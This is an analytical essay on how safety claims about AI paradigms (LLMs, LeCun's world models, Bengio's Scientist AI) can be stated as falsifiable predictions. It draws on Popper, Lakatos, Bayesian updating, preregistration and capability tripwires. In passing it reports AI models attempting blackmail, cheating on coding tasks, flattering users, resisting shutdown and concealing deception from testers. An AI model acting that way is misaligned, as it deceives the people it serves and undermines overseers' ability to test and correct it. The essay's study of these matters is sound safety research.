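# Stating Safety Claims About AI Paradigms as Falsifiable Predictions, and Keeping the Commitment to Revise Them

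## Safety claims about kinds of AI, and what it means to commit to revising them

In AI research, a *paradigm* is a general way of building AI systems, defined by its architecture (how the parts of a system fit together), its training objective (what the training process optimises), or both. The dominant paradigm today is the large language model (LLM), which developers train to predict text and then adjust with feedback and further training. Most of its rivals are proposals or small prototypes. Some researchers make a *paradigm safety claim*, which is a claim that systems built in one paradigm will be safer, or easier to make safe, than those built in another, including at higher capability. Such claims influence where money and research careers go, and people have to judge them long before the systems that matter most exist.

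Suppose a research group argues that a model that only makes predictions, and has no goals, will have no reason to deceive anyone. The group trains a small version, tests it for deception and finds almost none. It cites this result in talks and grant applications. Two years later, a larger version misleads its testers in a few per cent of trials. Members of the group reply that the test measured role-play, that the training data held too many human conversations, or that someone had fine-tuned the larger version, so it was never a pure predictor. Any of these explanations may be right. But because nobody wrote down at the start what result would count against the claim, nobody, including the group, can now tell a fair correction from an excuse.

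Each of those replies is an objection to an *auxiliary assumption*, an extra premise needed to derive a prediction from a claim, such as "this test measures deception" or "this model belongs to the paradigm". Every test of a broad claim relies on such assumptions. The remedy is to settle as many of them as possible beforehand and to make a *falsifiable prediction* by specifying, before anyone knows the result, an observation that would count against the claim.

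### Absolute, comparative and conditional claims

The evidence that could count against a paradigm safety claim depends on the claim's form. An absolute claim is that a paradigm is safe without qualification, usually in the words "safe by design". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and critic of LLMs, has made one for several years. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed among his aims for future AI that systems be "controllable & safe" by design and not through fine-tuning. He repeated the point in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and added that LLMs depend on fine-tuning. His company, AMI Labs, describes the systems it is building in the same terms. They are to use a world model, which predicts the state of the world that will follow a given action, and to plan their actions subject to safety guardrails. Neither the slides nor the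 company's statement includes a result that would show the design to be unsafe. An absolute claim needs such a result more than most claims do, though slides and a home page are perhaps not where one would expect to find it.

Claims that a kind of AI is safe "by design" are hard to refute in practice because the phrase refers to an ideal design, so an advocate can blame any failure on a faulty implementation. This is true even though absolute claims are in principle the easiest to refute, since one unsafe system is enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes safety by design as the attempt to construct systems with principled safety guarantees, and notes that even a mathematical guarantee may rest on too narrow a formal definition of safety. A system could then satisfy the proof and still cause a catastrophe.

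A comparative claim is that one paradigm is safer than another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes both an absolute and a comparative claim about Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. The absolute claim is that the system is "trustworthy and safe by design". The comparative claim is that it becomes safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. The comparative claim is much more useful to a tester because it commits its proponents to a trend, which can be tested on a series of modest systems without waiting for a superhuman one. The test requires measuring both kinds of system at similar capability and with similar safeguards. Otherwise a weak predictor will look safer than a strong agent merely because it can do less.

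LeCun also makes a comparative claim. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous". Such a claim can hold despite evidence that world models are unsafe, if LLM agents turn out to be worse, and it can fail even when both look harmless.

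Conditional claims have the form "safer as long as X holds". Much of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, consists of such claims. Dung and Mai point out that training on human ratings makes a model safer only if the raters can recognise good performance, and that having two AI systems debate before a human judge works only if truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. The best-known conditional claim about a paradigm is that models that reason in readable text are safer as long as the text reflects what drives their behaviour. This claim depends on *monitorability*, which is how well people can judge a model's behaviour from what they can observe, including its written reasoning.

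Someone who makes a conditional claim can save it after any failure by saying that the condition X must have lapsed, so X needs to be measured separately from safety. Advocates also often leave the level of capability out of their conditions. Dung and Mai list a general failure mode in which a technique provides safety up to some level of AI capability and fails beyond it.

Critics of a paradigm should make predictions, just as its advocates should. The best-known pessimistic claim about the current paradigm comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them as saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This is an absolute claim about danger instead of safety, and it is vague in the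 same way as "never a pure predictor". If a superintelligence turned out benign, one could say that its builders' techniques had not been remotely like today's.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the objection more forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI systems should have testable consequences for existing systems, and that without these it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. Their best illustration is a list of six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence that AI systems acquire alien drives. The list includes a Claude model's attempts at blackmail, another Claude model's regular cheating on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users. Barnett and colleagues read the same six cases as evidence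 of human-like drives. Neither side had said in advance which behaviours would count as alien and which as human, so the cases cannot be used to decide between the two readings.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Kraus reports, that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Some readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues made a similar point, that the worrying behaviours may appear only in very capable systems. This may well be true, but Kraus replies that nobody has shown why the break between the two regimes should be so clean. Anyone who considers good behaviour in weak systems poor evidence also has to explain why bad behaviour in the same systems is better evidence. The critics' position has a similar gap. Barnett and colleagues, who published the essay on the website of their company Mechanize, argue that LLMs have become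 much more controllable through repeated deployment and repair, but they do not name a result that would change their minds about whether this will continue.

### What preregistration and capability thresholds contribute

Two existing practices each supply part of what is missing. The first, *preregistration*, means depositing dated hypotheses, methods and rules of interpretation before seeing the data. Its main contribution is to settle in advance how the results will be interpreted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers state their primary outcome, their statistical test and the rule they will use to interpret the result, such as a minimum effect size. They must also disclose what they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the other versions.

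Researchers can commit in advance even to the wording of their conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, sorted possible results into categories and tied each category to a specific commitment in its abstract. It also lists its *deviations*, which are departures from a registered plan, whether disclosed or not. According to the methods section, the researchers registered their plan before posting the preprint, but the date they first saw the data matters more here.

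Registering a prediction does not oblige anyone to act on the result, though. A group can honestly report that its prediction failed and carry on as before. A developer can commit to act by setting a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form. If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires that the developer deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store the model only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely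 to steal it. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even keep such a model.

The primer acknowledges a gap between X and anything evaluators can measure. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and ask them to build the weapon. Evaluators can approximate it with harmless substitutes in a laboratory or, much more cheaply, with questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is near it. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests indicate that the capability is close, without waiting for proof that it is present. Thresholds also allow a person who expects the capability next year and a person who never expects it to sign the same commitment, because it binds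 only if the capability arrives. This advantage carries over to disputes about paradigms. Several AI companies have published frameworks of this kind.

### Revision tripwires

The Carnegie primer uses "tripwire" for a capability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. Here, a *revision tripwire* is an observation, named in advance, that obliges the claimant to lower their stated confidence in a belief about a whole paradigm, or to change plans that rest on that belief.

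An event can require new safeguards while giving little reason to revise a safety claim about a paradigm, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an LLM becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Its developer has to add safeguards, but optimists and pessimists about the paradigm both expected LLMs to grow more capable. Now suppose a small Scientist AI prototype, far too weak to hurt anyone, gives more misleading answers each time its builders add computing power. The prototype is nowhere near a capability threshold and needs no new safeguards, but the trend is the opposite of what Bengio and colleagues expect. Anyone who had put 80 per cent on their comparative claim should lower that probability. A tripwire for this case would state the initial 80 per cent, how large the trend must be to count, and the lower probability to adopt if it is that large.

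It would also need an *adjudicator*, a person or body other than the claimant who decides whether the observation has occurred, and an *amendment rule*, fixed in advance, for who may change the commitment, when, and what happens to the old version. Without them, the claimant can decide that the trend was not large enough. Dung and Mai come close to describing a tripwire when they recommend keeping alternative training methods in reserve. They write that if resistance to shutdown became recognisable as a major problem in current systems, being able to switch to a paradigm where it is less likely would be a great advantage. Their recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much resistance would count as a major problem or who would have to recognise it.

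*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes reconstructing the missing commitments afterwards. It imagines what a cautious person would have written in 2020, for instance that developers should pause if an AI shows what looks like deception or pretends to be aligned. It then observes that models have "done or nearly-done" everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. The exercise has some value as a reminder of how expectations drift, but it is weak evidence because its author wrote the triggers knowing what had happened, and because people could dispute what counts as "nearly". Someone writing in 2020 could have specified how near was near enough.

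### Why early good results deserve caution

A new paradigm usually accumulates good results before anyone specifies what finding would require revising the claim that it is safe. The first difficulty is that these results come from weak systems. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, calls this the "lab mice problem": researchers want to know about advanced systems but have only simpler ones to study. When the essay appeared, it could say that hardly any AI system deceived its supervisors. That is no longer true of LLMs, which have behaved deceptively in experiments cited by Bengio and colleagues. The problem remains for the paradigms proposed as alternatives. V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun favours, planned movements for robot arms that picked up and placed objects, after training on less than 62 hours of robot video. This is an impressive robotics result,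 but an arm that moves objects has no opportunity to deceive a supervisor or work around a guardrail, so its good behaviour is very weak evidence about whether a much more capable planner would do either.

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how probable it is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a small prototype would pass a deception test with probability 0.95 if its paradigm is safer, and with probability 0.90 if it is not, because small systems rarely deceive. The ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began at 50 per cent confidence should move to about 51 per cent. The ratio for a failure is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which should lower that person's confidence to about 33 per cent. In general, when nearly every system passes a test, a pass is almost no evidence for the claim. A *severe test*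 is one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Most early tests of a new paradigm are not severe.

A good test result can be ambiguous even when the system is more capable. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the situation to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean for years because he hid his doping well. If testers find fewer deceptive acts after a change in training, the model may have become more honest, better at concealment, or better at judging when it would get caught.

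The people who run the early tests also tend to have a stake in the results. They are often the only ones who can build the system, and they have spent years on it, sometimes with a great deal of other people's money. AMI Labs, for example, had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. Even honest testers therefore have a reason to prefer one reading of an unclear result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their decision criteria before any decision about deployment, so that they can't reframe the result later. It treats the conflict of interest as a problem that no change in method can resolve, and recommends independent evaluation to address it.

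The stake matters more because the measurements leave a lot of room for choice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how measured safety changes with the scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. In that study, the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it. The study registered 29 separate choices that an analyst could have made differently. If each offered only two options, they would combine into more than 500 million possible analyses. The paper describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, so readers of most published work cannot know how many of the alternatives the researchers tried.

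Pass marks can be adjusted in the same way. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes checkpoints that an AI system must pass before release, publishes its evaluation plan before any results because someone who tunes a threshold after seeing the outcomes can make almost any safeguard look effective. A team that hoped for a deception rate under 1 per cent and measured 3 per cent can claim that 5 per cent was always the sensible limit. Critics of the paradigm can also wait for the result and then decide that any rate above zero proves their case.

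## When an observation can count against a safety claim about a whole paradigm

In 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper began to worry about theories that seemed to explain everything. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any behaviour this way. Under Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child both feel inferior, and each needs to prove that he dares to do what he did. The dispute over whether blackmail and flattery by AI models reveal alien drives or human ones is similar, since each side can explain every case once it has happened.

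Einstein's theory of gravitation impressed Popper because it could easily have failed. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, so stars near the Sun during an eclipse should appear slightly further from it than night photographs would suggest. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift in 1919, and its absence would have refuted the theory. Popper admits in a footnote that this is a little too simple, because older physics could account for about half of the shift on one assumption about the nature of light. Deciding between the theories therefore required measuring the size of the shift. Similarly, a prediction such as "deception becomes rarer as the predictor grows" is risky only if it includes an amount, because deception might become a little rarer in any paradigm as training methods improve.

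Popper concluded that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. People therefore have to agree beforehand which observations would refute it, and he doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so. He also described two ways of escaping refutation. Astrologers make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. The followers of Marx, in his account, began with testable predictions, saw them fail, and then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper called this a "conventionalist stratagem". A theory can always be saved this way, but it loses some or all of its scientific standing.

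The phrase "safe by design" can be as vague as an astrologer's prediction, so that no observation counts against it. The reply "that system was not a true instance of the paradigm" can easily become a conventionalist stratagem, because it turns a claim about behaviour into a definition. If a predictor that deceives people no longer counts as a predictor, then "predictors never deceive" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to build.

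Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares have met each new piece of evidence by saying that their theories were always compatible with it. They accuse the pair of either reinterpreting old claims or having made them too vague to begin with, and think it makes no difference which. It does make some difference to the remedy, though, because a vague claim needs to be made more precise, whereas someone who has reinterpreted a failed prediction also has to record the failure.

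Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of statement, not to test truth or importance. He thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that much of what Freud and Adler said was of considerable importance, even though he considered their theories untestable. A researcher who cannot yet say what would refute a safety claim about a paradigm may still be right, but cannot say that experiments support the claim.

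### Which premise to blame for a failure

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experimenter never tests a hypothesis on its own, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to our beliefs as a whole. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis. For example, someone who claims that predictors without goals stay honest as they grow might predict that a particular model will deceive its testers in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. That prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions: the model is a pure predictor, its training worked as intended, the test measures deception, and the model could not tell that it was being tested. If the model deceives its testers in 3 per cent of trials, then the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. We cannot tell which by logic alone, so the claimant can blame the training without making a logical error.

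A good result depends on the same assumptions as a bad one, but advocates mention them less often when the result is good. A deception rate of zero means little if the model could tell it was being tested. Anyone willing to blame a failure on the assumption that it couldn't tell should doubt that assumption just as much after a success.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also failed to fit the theory. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were reasonable when they were made, because each specified where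 to look for the new planet.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a general account of science around this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls it a "radical revision" of Popper's criterion. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core that its adherents refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When observations do not fit, they alter a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around the core. Every programme has unexplained observations at every stage, so their existence cannot distinguish good programmes from bad ones.

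A programme is *progressive* if it leads to new facts that nobody expected. Lakatos's example is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return seventy-two years ahead. A programme is *degenerating* if its adherents only adjust it to facts they already know. Lakatos thought Marxism had become degenerating because its adherents explained the rising living standards of workers, the revolution in backward Russia, and the revolts in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only after they happened.

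This distinction helps with the imaginary research group whose larger predictor misled its testers. Suppose the group blames fine-tuning. Its reply is progressive if it also predicts that an identical model without the fine-tuning will deceive testers in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and that the same fine-tuning will make the small model deceptive too. If the group blames human conversations in the training data, deception should fall as developers remove them. If it says the test really measured role-play, deception should disappear once testers remove any hints of a fictional setting. Each of these predictions could fail. A group that makes no such predictions, or that sees one fail and moves on to the next excuse, is in a degenerating programme. Outsiders can see this only if the group records its changes. How far a disclosed deviation weakens a test is partly an empirical question.

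Lakatos would still have been sceptical about asking anyone to name in advance the result that would make them give up a paradigm. Some Newtonians, he said, would have been as nonplussed by that question as some Marxists. He wanted critics to treat new programmes leniently because they may need decades to produce anything. He also held that there is "no refutation without a better theory". He did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as the record remained public.

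These are good reasons not to demand that researchers abandon a young paradigm after one bad result, but much weaker reasons not to set a revision tripwire, which may only require them to lower their confidence in the claim. Lakatos was also thinking mainly of theories whose errors waste scientists' time, whereas leniency towards a safety claim puts other people at risk when a developer relies on the claim to release a system. And a comparative claim already includes a rival paradigm, so a bad result for one paradigm can count in favour of another.

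### How much a result should change a stated confidence

Neither Popper nor Lakatos explains how much a single result should change someone's mind. Probability theory gives an amount if the claimant states a few probabilities before the test. Suppose a researcher is 70 per cent confident that a paradigm stays safe at higher capability, and runs a test on an existing model. If the claim is true, a clean result has probability 0.95, since even a safe system will sometimes trigger a false alarm. If the claim is false, the probability of a clean result depends on how demanding the test is. It might be 0.85 for an easy test, which most models pass, and 0.30 for a demanding one.

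Bayes' rule gives the researcher's confidence after a clean result on the easy test:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.665 / 0.920 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation for each possible outcome gives the following figures.

| Test | Chance of a clean result beforehand | Confidence after a clean result | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 72% | 44% |
| Demanding | 75.5% | 88% | 14% |

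A clean result on the easy test raises the researcher's confidence by only about two percentage points. The researcher would need ten or eleven independent results like this to gain as much confidence as from one clean result on the demanding test. Eleven tests of the same small model by the same team, with similar questions, are far from independent. A long list of passed tests can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

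The demanding test would detect an unsafe paradigm 70 per cent of the time, and the easy test only 15 per cent. This makes the demanding test close to what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. In her account, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed such a test. She assigns probabilities like these to the testing procedure, not to the claim itself. People who cannot agree whether to start at 70 per cent or 20 per cent can use her approach, because they may still agree on how often a test would catch a deceptive model.

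Popper would have objected to the calculation. Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper denied that evidence supports theories inductively and allowed only deductive inference. According to Lakatos, Popper also thought every theory had a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. A probability of zero is most plausible for laws meant to hold everywhere and always. But a claim about the systems developers will build over the next twenty years covers a finite number of cases, and funders who must choose between paradigms already act on some degree of confidence.

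The figures for the demanding test also show that no one can expect a test to raise their confidence on average. The researcher has a 75.5 per cent chance of ending at 88 per cent confidence and a 24.5 per cent chance of ending at 14 per cent. Weighted by these chances, the average is 70 per cent, which is where the researcher began. The possible gains and losses balance in this way for every test, so someone who is sure that the next round of testing will increase their confidence should either increase it now or accept that the round is not a test.

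Excuses made after the fact break this balance. Suppose the researcher thinks the test has a one in five chance of being broken, and that a broken test reports a failure half the time whatever the truth. If the researcher states this doubt beforehand, a failure lowers confidence to 33 per cent instead of 14, and a clean result raises it to 86 per cent instead of 88. If the researcher raises the doubt only after failures, the average confidence after the test is about 75 per cent, five points higher than at the start. If the researcher dismisses every failure, the average is about 84 per cent, so the researcher can expect to gain 14 points of confidence just by running the test, whether or not the paradigm is safe.

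The numbers 0.85 and 0.30 are judgements, and an advocate and a critic will probably choose different ones. But they can argue about the numbers before the result comes in, when neither knows which choice will help their case. Deciding what rate of deception should count as a failure is a separate problem.

### Whether present systems are evidence about far more capable ones

All these calculations assume that a model's behaviour today has some connection with the behaviour of later, much more capable systems. Some researchers think there is almost none. They point out that the original fears about AI concerned systems that can model the world and carry out long-range plans as people do, only better. Humans are the only known planners of this kind, and they deceive and plot against each other. If LLMs show no sign of hidden plotting, these researchers conclude that LLMs are not yet systems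 of that kind. The same properties that make LLMs safe also limit what they can do, and developers are working to remove those limits.

On this view, the likely mistake is that a developer correctly concludes that its current models are safe, then changes the architecture to overcome some limitation. It keeps calling the result an LLM and doesn't notice that the reason for its conclusion no longer applies. In the example, today's models are equally likely to pass a test whether or not the later systems will be safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the researcher stays at 70 per cent however many tests the models pass.

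A narrower version of the argument concerns opportunity. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues, S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. adds that today's best models can probably detect when people are testing them. Unlike a car maker, which can crash a nearly exact copy of the car it sells, an AI developer cannot safely give a model a real chance to seize power, and a capable model may be able to distinguish a staged chance from a real one.

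In one pessimistic illustration, two dozen things change between the stage at which developers can observe failures and the stage at which a failure kills them. Twelve of the changes give early signs, and developers foresee and test for another six. Only two-thirds of their solutions survive the remaining six changes, which the illustration treats as fatal. But safeguards can overlap. If any one of several monitors can stop a dangerous action, two-thirds of them is enough, as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. The number of changes is also not very informative by itself, because a change matters most if the AI is already working against its developers and waiting for that change.

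People who hold the objection have occasionally said what would change their minds. One described an AI that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software. The AI recognises the problem without inventing a false solution, breaks it into smaller ones, builds new concepts on top of other new concepts, and fits the result into software that works about as well as a human programmer's. The AI would have to do things like this often, in most fields, and without much special preparation by people. It would also have to resemble current systems and remain safe in the way LLMs are said to be.

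In Popper's terms this is a real commitment, because it rules out general reasoning of this quality without the dangers that supposedly come with it. But it is incomplete as a tripwire for revision. A model that proves new theorems on request would meet only part of the description, which also requires discovering, in the middle of another job, that new theory is needed. Nobody is assigned to decide whether that is close enough, and the description includes no number for how much confidence should change. The person who holds this view accepted that the bar was high and, when pressed for an easier test, had little to offer.

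Another pessimist accepted that things would probably turn out well if training on human ratings kept working up to systems as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This person expected the method to break down in systems that understand their own situation well, pursue goals persistently and reason in ways that people cannot read. These conditions are more useful for testing because developers can measure each one as models improve. Such people also mention a third observation, that humanity is still alive in twenty or thirty years. That would be informative, but it would come too late to guide anyone choosing a paradigm now.

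The main counterargument is that a theory compatible with everything before the disaster should be judged less likely than one that makes sharp predictions that come true. Suppose one theory gives a probability of 0.8 to what testers then observe, while its rival gives it only 0.2 because it allows almost anything. The likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 against the vague theory, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the vague one a probability of 20 per cent. Barnett and colleagues make a less formal version of this argument. If a colleague brings home-made biscuits to the office, they might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but most of us do not take this seriously without specific evidence. They think we should treat the idea that chatbots are secretly murderous the same way.

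They also dispute the pessimists' account of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore expect a much closer match between training and behaviour. A reader of the essay objected that the rule for updating the network is simple enough to fit into DNA, and that developers mostly choose their training objectives by seeing what works. Experiments on existing models could at least help to settle this disagreement.

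Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them. They therefore reject a sharp line between the stage at which developers can learn from failures and the stage at which they cannot. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If they are right, the middle range will supply the evidence that is missing today. Their claim is itself a forecast, and somebody could write down now what they expect to see in that range.

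One main answer from defenders of the pessimistic view is that a theory about a later stage makes no predictions about the present. Someone with a good theory of Go should not lose credit for failing to predict chess moves. Pessimists can use the same short-term forecasts as everyone else, and then the observation favors neither side because both gave it the same probability. The probability reasoning is right, but it also means pessimists can't count bad behavior in current models as evidence for their view.

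The other answer is that an outcome may be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. But we know this because physicists have measured many such atoms. Most confident long-range forecasts also imply predictions about earlier events. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next month, even without knowing its colour. It is reasonable to ask pessimists for a few intermediate predictions like this, but not to expect them to forecast everything.

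As present evidence, S.K. cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and two Claude models that showed a similar fixation. S.K. considers this fixation an alien drive, and it is a better candidate than blackmail or flattery, which people also practise. But S.K. found the example after the fact. An advance prediction would be that new models will keep developing fixations with no counterpart in human writing, and that these will survive attempts to train them away. S.K. also argues that if AI drives did turn out to be human, aligning AI could be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. That may be true, but if alien and human drives both lead to disaster, evidence about which kind AI systems have cannot support the prediction of disaster.

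A theory also gains little from predicting what people in the field already knew. Some people credit the pessimists with predicting that AI systems would find ways to earn rewards without doing what their designers wanted, but another reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had seen this decades ago. In a paper from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it went round in circles.

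Other readers defended arguments that do not rest on experiments. One noted that when researchers do demonstrate a worrying behaviour, critics dismiss the demonstration as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. The complaint is fair, because such a demonstration can refute the claim that a paradigm makes deception impossible, even if we learn little from it about how common deception will be.

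### Which claims each argument reaches

The argument that present systems are uninformative most weakens absolute safety claims that extend to superhuman systems, because good results from small models cannot establish much about a system that could succeed in taking power and can detect that it could. But an absolute claim also covers weak systems, so a weak system's bad behavior refutes it without any extrapolation, provided the claimant agreed beforehand to count that system as an instance of the paradigm.

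The argument applies less to comparative claims that predict a trend, such as the one Bengio and colleagues make for Scientist AI. Proponents should state the range over which they expect the trend to hold, because the argument applies again beyond it. Conditional claims are partly protected for a different reason: developers can measure the condition again in each new model and may notice when it no longer holds.

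Anyone with a theory about how training works should make sharp predictions from it. That includes pessimists who claim that developers do not get what they train for, and Barnett and colleagues, who believe that repeated correction will keep making models more controllable. The argument that a system able to defeat humanity would need to misbehave only once does not require such predictions, because it is about what follows from a certain level of power. People have to judge it on its premises.

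Most people will think that we can learn something about later systems from today's models, but not everything, and the earlier example can include this view. Suppose the researcher sees only a 30 per cent chance that the demanding test reveals anything about later systems. If it reveals nothing, weak models pass it 95 per cent of the time whether or not the safety claim is true. A clean result then raises confidence from 70 to about 75 per cent, instead of 88, while a failure still lowers it to about 32 per cent. So it can be consistent to learn little from good behaviour in weak systems and more from bad behaviour.

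Whether it is consistent to count a weak system's failure against a safety claim depends on how often weak systems fail for irrelevant reasons. If an uninformative test produces failures half the time, for example through role-play or faulty scoring, a failure lowers confidence in the claim only to about 60 per cent. Critics who treat every lapse by a current model as a warning assume that irrelevant failures are rare. They can check this by running the same test on systems that nobody suspects of deception.

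## Scientist AI: a formal safety argument with a stated way to refute it

Few advocates of an AI paradigm have described an experiment that could prove them wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe one for Scientist AI. They define a dangerous system, prove an upper limit on the probability that training will produce one, and explain what finding would undermine their case that this limit is low. Most of them work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

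### How Scientist AI would work

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training pushes these answers towards a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities someone would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving shorter ones more weight, and updating on all the training data with Bayes' rule. There are far too many explanations to do this exactly, so the Predictor can only approximate the result.

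Before training, software sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed code go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but the data would record only that the society said so. The Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true, and the rest of the evidence should push its estimate close to zero. An LLM learns to continue human text, including text in which people deceive each other or pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues expect that a network trained to explain such text will not learn to deceive or pursue goals itself. They specify what the sorting software must do but do not provide a finished algorithm.

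A predictor might also learn to influence the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. He can make his forecast come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the match. To remove this incentive, the designers forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, a rule they call *consequence-invariance*. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the network by how well each one did after release. The Predictor can still forecast what would happen if someone published its answer, but training never rewards it for bringing about a particular outcome. *by not desiring* compares this ideal to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whatever the moral character of the person sleeping underneath.

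Any agency the system needs, such as searching a database or choosing an action, belongs in separate code that people can audit. This code also runs a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. If the Predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that answering will lead to harm, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

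### How the claim changed between 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued for this design without equations. Their claim that more computing power makes it safer depends on the training objective having a single best solution, which the network should approach as computing power grows. They wanted scientists to use the system in research, and developers to use it as a check on AI agents and to build superintelligent systems more safely.

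The 2026 claim is narrower. The earlier paper called the whole system safe by design, but Bengio and colleagues now argue only that, under certain assumptions, training the Predictor is unlikely to produce a network that does harm by behaving as if it had a goal of its own. They exclude misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through specially written queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact.

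The claim about computing power still appears, but mainly in an appendix. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system's safety approaches that of the posterior with a guardrail. No finite series of bad results can refute this claim, because an advocate can always reply that the system is not yet close enough to the limit. The authors also accept that errors need not fall steadily along the way. Their main theorem doesn't predict a trend either, since it gives the same upper bound at every step of training. The 2025 wording is therefore the better one for testing whether Scientist AI becomes safer as it grows.

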